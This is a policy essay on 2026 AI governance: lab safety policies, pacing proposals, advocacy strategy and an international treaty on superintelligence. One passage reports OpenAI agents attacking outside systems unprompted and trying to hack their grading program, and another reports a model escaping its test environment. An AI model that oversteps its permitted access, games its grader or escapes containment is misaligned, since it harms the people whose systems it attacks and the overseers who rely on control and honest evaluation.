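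The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it recommends to the whole industry. The industry recommendations are much stricter for models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. For these models, Anthropic plans on its own to log all critical development work and have AI check the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment, pursue ambitious security research, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It also recommends controls that hold even against the company's own chief executive.

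Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the stricter column by itself, though it clearly could and has judged the sacrifice too great. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the old policy had presented some of what are now industry recommendations as unilateral commitments.

An appendix adds commitments that bind Anthropic only if others are in a certain position. The table restates them, and its last row describes the case they don't cover.

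| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
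| A close rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is the case the philosophers were arguing about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it could still decide not to.

The condition for the promise in the second row is also hard to meet, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant rival. Suppose there are four rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance (an invented figure) of having good safeguards. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Even if they all did, Anthropic would need to know it, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

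In fairness to Anthropic, it changed its promise publicly, with reasons, and before keeping it required much sacrifice. Professor Procrastinate would have helped the editor by giving her similar notice. But anyone who supported lighter regulation because of Anthropic's promise still has a reasonable grievance.

Anthropic's conditional clauses set out when it will do more, whereas the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI do less in some circumstances. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

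Fortune (2025) reported criticism centred on OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released such a system. The statement also appears in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, followed by the same four conditions. The reasoning is like that of the owner of the tenth factory on a dead river, who sees little point in treating the factory's waste. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model protects few people.

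In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore the effects of an act because they are very small. Suppose, using invented figures, that five labs each loosen their safeguards after a careless release, and each adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. Each lab may consider its own addition too small to matter, but together they add 2 points. Requiring each lab to stay safer than the careless one doesn't prevent this, since the worst lab still sets the floor for everyone else. A better clause would have OpenAI ask what would happen if every lab in its position loosened its safeguards.

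The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### What Anthropic did alone in 2026

The breach also helped change Amodei's mind. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program grading them. In his September essay, Amodei called the economic damage minimal but worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He said less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too. His other reason for slowing down was that AI had begun speeding up AI research, so progress might become too fast for people to control.

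The essay's one unilateral commitment was to give a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished products. There is a precedent in banking, where government supervisors already work in banks' offices. This access also matters for conditional promises, because a promise to stop if a rival does is worth little when neither side can see whether the other has stopped.

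Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, described further steps and proposed legislation. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic had also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

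*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

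The 14-day wait sounds smaller than the training delay but would have more effect, because it would apply to each new frontier model, whereas the training delay happens once. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

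These figures also measure only delay. If the six weeks keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model, they will be worth far more than a three-day delay. But Amodei's own argument in September was that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Three days is less than 1 per cent of a year, and four weeks is about 8 per cent. So even by his account, most of the benefit has to come from what other people do.

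Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would expose a sham announced so publicly. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if they have access to the training schedule and may publish what they find.

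### "If we stop, worse actors lead"

Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Part of his case is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The general argument, that a careful lab which stops only hands the lead to somebody worse, holds only if several claims are all true.

1. **The rivals would carry on.** In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its own frontier training after a model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported. On the day of Amodei's second essay, the company's leaders proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. So at least one rival sometimes slows down for reasons of its own. China's response is much less certain.
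2. **The rivals are worse, and by a wide margin.** Every lab can believe this about itself. If four labs each think they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. A lab should therefore rely on comparisons that outsiders have made.
3. **Being in front makes the others safer.** Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. On 16 November, two months after his commitment on evaluators, OpenAI announced its own scheme with METR and three other organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It may have followed Anthropic's example, but it had also just had a serious breach, and the White House had been urging similar steps.
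4. **Staying in doesn't speed up the race by too much.** Amodei admits that a company at the front accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place, though with less force.
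5. **There is nothing useful between stopping and carrying on.** This is false, as Anthropic's own delay shows.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put numbers on the argument. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and 60 per cent when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. But staying in the race doesn't guarantee winning it. Suppose Anthropic has a 40 per cent chance of leading if it continues. The chance that things go well is then

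0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68,

and the advantage over stopping is 8 percentage points, where it looked like 20. If Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, and the hurry lowers the odds by more than 8 points whoever leads, Anthropic should stop. The same is true if its stopping would lead the others to slow down enough to raise their odds from 60 to more than 68 per cent. None of these figures rests on data, but they show how small an effect could reverse the conclusion.

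Lifland questions the assumption that stopping has to be permanent. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. Its plan depends on the talks having a real chance of success, and on companies being able to restart after a pause without having lost their staff and customers.

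The argument about worse actors is stronger against long halts than short ones. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a lead in that range, a six-week delay uses up between 12 and 23 per cent of it, and a two-year halt by Americans alone would use up all of it. A lab can therefore accept the argument and still be obliged to delay for several more weeks. It should also write down what would make it stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and this promise would be easier to check if the company named the evidence that would persuade it.

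### Should an interested company set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies politics and technology, thinks these debates start from the wrong place because they leave the decision with the company. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The company made its stock market debut in November, less than two weeks before the second essay. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy is some evidence for the claim about revision.

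Karpf argues that embedded evaluators would lack the power of bank supervisors, who are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic would admit evaluators voluntarily, and they would work in its offices beside people who earn several times as much. Matching those salaries would require money from funders with a stake in the company, and without matching pay the evaluators would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also quotes a critic who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

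Amodei gave part of an answer in his September essay, which called on governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment. In November he asked for mandatory rules that would bind Anthropic too. A lab can restrain itself without anyone's permission, and its restraint can be worthwhile even if its motives are mixed. But if it set limits for everyone else, people with no say in the company would have to live with its choices. Karpf is right on this point, and a public authority should decide how fast the industry may go, using the labs' evidence without letting them write the rules.

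The labs have taken some precautions to keep their evaluators independent. OpenAI's scheme has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic bars organisations from reviewing its risk reports if they have a financial interest in it or depend entirely on companies like it, and it lets reviewers publish their concerns if they protect confidential information. These rules do more to limit the revolving door between labs and evaluators than to give evaluators authority, because each lab can still rewrite them. A government could charge every frontier lab a fee and pay the evaluators from it, much as drug companies' fees pay for reviewers at the FDA. Until one does, a lab that wants outsiders to believe its promises could sign a multi-year contract with its evaluators that it can't end early, and let them say publicly when it has refused them something.

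## Choosing what to ask for

Advocates depend on other people to delay a training run or let evaluators into a lab, so they have to decide how much to ask of them. A request big enough to solve the problem may have almost no chance of being granted, while one that nobody opposes may change very little.

### Useful or feasible

A forum post on AI governance from when ChatGPT was new called this the usefulness-feasibility tradeoff. A proposal's usefulness is how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe if somebody carried it out, and its feasibility is the chance that somebody will.

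The post described a hypothetical lab choosing between two safety standards. Under the outside-audit standard, an independent organisation closely examines the lab every quarter, and the lab may not do a training run above a certain size without strong evidence that the run is safe. Under the internal-audit standard, the lab designs its own checks and has to tell an outside body only when its auditors find something they themselves define as dangerous. A lab will usually prefer internal audits because they cost it less, but they also protect the public less.

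The tradeoff has exceptions. Even a purely selfish lab wants good cybersecurity, which also keeps dangerous models away from thieves. Advocates can sometimes make a demanding measure more feasible by showing clearly what it would prevent, since many people who run labs worry about catastrophe.

The post also warned about safety-washing, in which a lab adopts an easy measure that makes it look careful without making it much safer. A mild standard can crowd out a stricter one, because a lab that has just accepted the mild one is less willing to change again and feels less pressure to. There may even be a race to the least demanding standard. If government agencies, funders, consultants and the labs' own policy teams all write standards, labs can choose the one that restricts them least, so anyone who wants a standard adopted has a reason to make it lenient. The post tentatively suggested that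 more people should work on useful ideas that looked infeasible, so that these would be ready if a frightening incident made people more willing to adopt them.

The post was mostly about voluntary standards, but California's SB 53 has since made something like the internal-audit standard compulsory for large developers. Amodei has asked for outside testing and a government power to block releases, which is much closer to the outside-audit standard. The race to the least demanding standard has also partly moved to legislatures, where companies may support a mild national law because it would replace stricter state ones.

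### Strong first or modest first

Suppose advocates can campaign for a strong law worth 100 points, which has a 0.05 chance of passing, or a modest law worth 8 points, which has a 0.5 chance. (All the figures in this example are invented for illustration.) They have time for both campaigns, one after the other. If they start with the strong law and fall back on the modest one when it fails, the expected value is

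0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 8 = 5 + 3.8 = 8.8.

If they start with the modest law and win it, they then campaign for the strong one, which now has some chance p. The strong law would replace the modest one, so it would add 92 points to the 8 they already have. If they lose the modest law, they still try for the strong one at its original chance of 0.05. The expected value is

0.5 × (8 + 92p) + 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 6.5 + 46p.

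The two plans are equal when p is the strong law's original chance, which is 0.05 here. This holds for any figures, because if neither campaign affects the other's chances, the advocates end up trying for both laws and keeping the better one they win, in either order. Starting with the modest law is better only if winning it makes the strong law more likely.

The calculation behind that conclusion assumes that a failed campaign for the strong law would not harm the modest one, and it ignores delay. The table changes one assumption at a time.

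| Change | Strong first | Modest first | Modest first is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 6.5 + 46p | 5% |
| A failed strong campaign cuts the modest law's chance to 0.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 + 46p | 1.7% |
| A failed strong campaign raises the modest law's chance to 0.7 | 10.3 | 6.5 + 46p | 8.3% |
| A law won in the second campaign adds a fifth less value | 8.0 | 6 + 36.8p | 5.5% |
| The strong law's chance starts at 0.3 | 32.8 | 19 + 46p | 30% |

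Delay hardly matters here because it affects both plans. What a failed strong campaign does to the modest law matters more.

The last row shows when to worry about crowding out. If the strong law has only a 0.05 chance and the modest law eliminates that chance, the advocates lose 8.8 − 6.5 = 2.3 points by starting with the modest law. If the modest law instead triples the chance to 0.15, they gain 4.6 points. Crowding out does more harm when the strong law is more likely. If it starts with a 0.3 chance and the modest law eliminates that chance, the advocates lose 13.8 points. The odds of AI legislation have changed quickly, so a compromise that was sensible in 2023 could be a mistake in 2027.

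Advocates need only an average estimate of p, because the value of starting with the modest law rises linearly with p. If they think a small win is equally likely to lower the chance to 0.01 or raise it to 0.12, the average is 0.065, and they should start with the modest law.

### Do small wins lead to bigger ones?

Experiments on climate policy provide evidence of crowding out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, support for a carbon tax fell when researchers also offered a "nudge" that signed households up for green energy unless they opted out. The researchers proposed that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, and people still supported the nudge just as much. These experiments measured opinions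 at one moment, so they can't show what happens after a small law has been in force for years.

Smoking laws have a longer record, in which some partial restrictions led to stronger laws and others did not. Most American states first restricted smoking in bars with exemptions, such as designated smoking areas, and then gradually moved towards complete bans, according to *The Effect of Smoke-Free Air Law in Bars on Smoking Initiation*, which used data from 1997 to 2009. Holmes, King and Babb (2016), in *Stuck in Neutral*, counted 21 states, plus the District of Columbia, that introduced comprehensive bans for private workplaces, restaurants and bars between 2000 and 2009, but progress then stalled.

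France put both steps into one law, so campaigners did not need to win a second vote. The law banned smoking in workplaces, stations and schools from February 2007, and in bars and restaurants from January 2008. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* surveyed about 1,500 smokers and 500 non-smokers and found that support rose after the law took effect, even among smokers.

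Some state laws blocked local progress by barring towns and cities from passing stricter smoking rules. According to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, adoption of such tobacco laws peaked in the mid-1990s. In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal a ban on local smoking restrictions, and 12 states still had one at the end of 2011. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* identifies 11 states that barred stricter local workplace rules throughout 1999–2021, four of which had no local smoke-free laws at all. In Louisiana, 21 localities passed smoke-free laws, all after the state lifted its ban. However, 13 localities in Washington State passed workplace laws despite the state's ban.

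Campaigners kept accepting these clauses long after the drawbacks were known. According to *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US*, seven states added or widened a bar on local rules when they raised the minimum age for buying tobacco over the past decade or so, which increased the number of states with such a bar from 19 to 26.

In the United States, a weak drug law was a stepping stone to a stronger one, but only after a disaster. A 1906 act prohibited mislabelled medicines but did not make companies show that their products were safe. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and it killed about 100 people. The 1906 act had given the country inspectors who could find the bottles, but officials could seize them only because the company had called the medicine an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938, 32 years after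 the first act, Congress required evidence of safety before sale.

These cases suggest that a law's weakness matters less than whether it blocks stricter ones. If a smoking ban exempts bars, campaigners can still try to extend it later. But a law that forbids stricter local rules closes the route many states took to statewide bans, which often followed a critical mass of local ones. State AI laws play the role that town ordinances played for tobacco. Federal drafters, for example, borrowed from California's SB 53. A mild federal law may therefore raise p if it leaves states free to go further, but lower p if it permanently overrides state laws.

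However, the evidence is not strong enough to give a figure for p. States that moved from partial to complete smoking bans may have had strong campaigners from the start, in which case their early laws didn't cause the later ones. Voters could also judge a partial ban for themselves because they could see the smoke in bars, whereas few people can see whether an AI transparency rule is working.

### What radicals do for moderates

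The other uncertain figure is the modest law's chance of passing after a campaign for the strong one fails. Sociologists study a related phenomenon called radical flank effects, in which the more extreme part of a movement changes support for the moderate part. AI safety has both parts. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* describes "radicals" as people who want burdensome restrictions on AI development, and "moderates" as people who look for low-burden measures that companies might adopt.

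A movement's flank can be radical in what it demands or in how it campaigns, and *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested these separately. In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about one campaigning group and then about a second, moderate group. Everyone read the same description of the moderate group, but the first group's demands and tactics varied. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either marched peacefully, or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

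When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from about 69 to 73 points. When it made radical demands, support for the moderates did not change significantly. An animal rights experiment had a similar result. Radical demands and radical tactics both reduced support for the group that adopted them.

Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast between them more likely. Studies of real campaigns have found weaker or less consistent effects:

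- Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking a motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose, but there were also signs of polarisation.
- Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, studied 2,376 German news articles and about 225,000 reader comments. After a month with more coverage of the radical group Last Generation, articles and comments in left-leaning outlets were kinder to the moderate Fridays for Future, while comments in right-leaning outlets were more hostile. The gains did not last over longer periods.
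- A review of the research by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, concluded that radical groups can either help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals are violent.

*They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support by openly distancing themselves from radicals. AI protest groups seem to understand the danger of violence. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned it when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to an activist, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* A four-point gain for another organisation would also be a poor justification for violence.

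An advocate who demands a ban on superintelligence by introducing a bill is making a radical demand by ordinary means. The experimental evidence gives her no reason to expect this to make a transparency rule more or less popular. But the experiments concern public opinion, and legislators also bargain with one another. A committee chair may accept audits to avoid a ban, whatever voters think of the ban's advocates.

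One example of this kind of positioning comes from the House of Representatives, where members of both parties are forming a caucus on AI safety. One of its founders, the Democrat George Whitesides, told Newsweek that choosing between doing nothing and banning AI altogether was "a false choice". The demand for a ban lets him present guardrails as the middle way, though he might have done so without it, since the summer's incidents had already alarmed Congress.

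### Three requests from 2026

**A pause and a ban.** On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the United States would seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders said the future of humanity could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

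The effect of a strong request depends heavily on its wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that some models already on sale meet that definition. The agency's duties would include supervising the destruction of superintelligence, so those models could be destroyed. If the sponsors mean only future systems, saying so could make the bill more feasible without making it less useful.

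*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January. He will probably lead the committee on health, education and labour, which would let him hold hearings on AI, but he would not control the committee that received his bill. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has also called for a pause.

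Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that campaigners who rouse the public may not be able to control what it then demands. The midterms offer some support for this. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*), and Sanders called the results "an unmistakable message". But if a county turns away a data centre, the developer may just build it in the next county, and the models it runs would be no safer.

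**A transparency rule.** A federal law could require labs to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governance expert Nuala O'Connor sees support in both parties for independent testing and reporting, so this would probably be the easiest of the three requests to win. But California, New York and Illinois already have disclosure laws that cover many of the same companies, so a federal law would add less now than it would have in 2024. The best reason to pass one is that it would inform later decisions. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, argues that the public and policymakers can't decide democratically how fast AI should develop if they don't know what is happening inside the labs.

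**The tools for slowing down.** On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Their only request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace such development deliberately. More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

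Unlike a modest law, this request is meant to make a strong law possible. In the invented example, the value of starting with the strong law is 4 + 96s, where s is the strong law's chance. If the tools doubled s from 0.05 to 0.10, they would add 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4 points that a campaign for the modest law is worth on its own. If s were already 0.2, doubling it would add 19.2. Advocates should discount these gains for the chance that the government never builds the tools, but preparation is worth more as the strong law becomes more likely.

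The request is weak because nobody has settled what the tools are. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes limits on inputs such as computing power, safety tests that a lab must pass before going further, and speed limits on progress. He expects politicians to try to slow AI down before long. If they have no well-designed method by then, he thinks they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a lab or two. The June order that took two of Anthropic's models away from everyone suggests he is right to worry.

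Within about a week of the letter, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tentatively proposed American rules that could later grow into international ones. It argued that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, because they would have less capable models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal.

A government could also answer the letter with its own safety-washing, by appointing a working group and saying it had supported an international effort. The signatories could guard against this by naming an agency, a budget and a date by which inspectors should be able to check, for example, whether a data centre is training a model above an agreed size.

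### Saying what would be enough

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop. He was glad the letter existed but called it "a far cry from real candor". He thought phrases such as "address emerging risks" let readers imagine ordinary security problems while some signatories had human extinction in mind. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

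In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but defended the published one. He argued that many people would not have signed a letter that said "stop", and that the softer wording let people sign even if they disagreed about how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. Signatories could also go further in comments under their own names on the letter's website. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, for example, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

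A campaigner for a modest law has the same choice, since she can ask for the law without mentioning that she thinks it inadequate. Saying so may lose her some support, because a legislator who hears that a reporting rule is only the beginning may oppose it to avoid whatever comes next. Frightening descriptions may also fail to make people want to act. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites a trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults, in which extinction was the least effective of several AI harms at making people willing to act. That is a reason to open with something else, but it doesn't show that mentioning extinction later does damage.

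The carbon-tax experiments suggest the opposite. People who learned how little the nudge would do still supported it, and they no longer dropped their support for the tax. If AI rules work similarly, admitting that a modest law is insufficient would preserve support for a stronger one while losing little support for the modest one.

Suppose that saying nothing leaves the modest law with its 0.5 chance of passing but crowds out the strong one a little, so that p is 0.03. The plan of starting with the modest law is then worth 6.5 + 46 × 0.03 ≈ 7.9. Suppose candour lowers the modest law's chance to 0.45 but raises p to 0.06. The value becomes

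0.45 × (8 + 92 × 0.06) + 0.55 × 5 ≈ 8.8.

With these invented figures, candour pays unless it cuts the modest law's chance below about 0.34.

Another reason doesn't depend on the odds. Legislators and voters rely on what safety advocates tell them, and if they hear only praise for a transparency rule, they may reasonably conclude that it deals with the problem. An advocate who lets them believe this has misled them, even if every sentence she spoke was true. She can tell the committee that the rule will show which labs are taking risks but won't stop any of them, and that stopping them would require an office with testers and the power to refuse a release. She doesn't have to describe her whole ideal or her worst fears.

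## Two proposals judged from start to finish

An advocate who tells a committee that a transparency rule won't stop any lab should expect to be asked what would. One published answer is a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence in every country. A milder one is the federal law that Amodei outlined in November 2026, which would let labs keep operating with inspectors on site. Few serious proposals differ more, so these two are a good test of the whole procedure.

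Both proposals need only improve on the present arrangement. American labs voluntarily submit their models for testing under a framework that the government keeps secret, and three states require them to disclose their safety plans. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, calls the result "ad hoc governance" because the White House ends up deciding which models may be released. In late September 2026 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. In early December, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

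### A treaty to hold off superintelligence

The treaty comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team published in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify stopping development until somebody does, which might take decades.

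The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of an Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the council later, but it would stay small so it could change the rules quickly.

The central rule would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and developers could do smaller runs freely. The cap is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

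To enforce the cap, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and check how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If owners got half of that in practice, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². So someone with a hidden cluster of legal size couldn't easily break the ban but could evade the monitoring rule.

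Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, so the agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, and an inspector who found an unfamiliar method would have evidence of secret research.

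Neither government would have to trust the other, because each would keep gathering its own intelligence and inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitors into them. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips. A country caught working towards superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then any other means the members had of disrupting the work. Scher and colleagues compare this last step with past interventions against weapons programmes, so it presumably includes sabotage or force.

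### Judging the treaty

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody will adopt the agreement tomorrow and hope it can "serve as an end goal for AI governance". Since it is a goal, the fact that the Senate wouldn't ratify it next year doesn't count against it. The relevant questions are whether it is the right goal and whether that goal will stay the same.

Writing in November 2025, they believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today", but they warn that new methods could weaken it. By one estimate they rely on, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. If a dangerous model took 1,000 chips to train this year, for example, it would take about 333 next year, then 111, then 37, and after four years 12, which is under the limit of 16. The research ban is meant to prevent this. If the ban only halved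 the pace of progress, the same fall would take eight years.

Another part of the claim has become outdated faster. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to come before anyone trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, as they hand more of the work to AI. AI can't yet build its own successor unaided. But negotiators who started now would probably need a rule on using existing models for AI research, which the 2025 plan mostly lacks because it focuses on training.

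Only governments can bring the treaty about, and the United States and China matter most. Scher and colleagues judged that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. The signs since then are mixed. Trump called fears of extinction a hoax, and a Chinese spokesman complained of fear-mongering. But in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauds in his second essay. VandeHei and Allen add that British prime minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it.

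Scher and colleagues would begin with a hotline, which falls far short of putting inspectors in data centres. They describe a staged path that starts with transparency and confidence-building and works up to the full agreement, as arms control usually has. People now in office could feasibly carry out the early stages but have little chance of delivering the last one.

Some of the state functions the proposal needs already exist. Governments control exports of sensitive technology, inspect nuclear sites and run intelligence services that are used to looking for hidden equipment. A few companies make most of the advanced chips, so tracking new ones should be manageable. But governments lack a register of existing chips, a well-tested way to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, and a body of inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing accept. Asking owners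 to declare their chips wouldn't be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding some.

The results of partial adoption would depend heavily on what was missing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They count that as a failure, but Amodei would welcome even an extra year or two, so by his standard a two-country deal would be a considerable success.

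Leaving out one mechanism could be worse than leaving out countries. If governments capped training but let algorithms improve, the cap would become less effective every year. The treaty also lets factories keep making chips so that people can keep using today's AI. As with a training-only pause, computing power would accumulate while the cap held, and governments would have an incentive to use it immediately if the treaty collapsed. Scher and colleagues concede that a country could break out quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had scrapped the chips and the factories.

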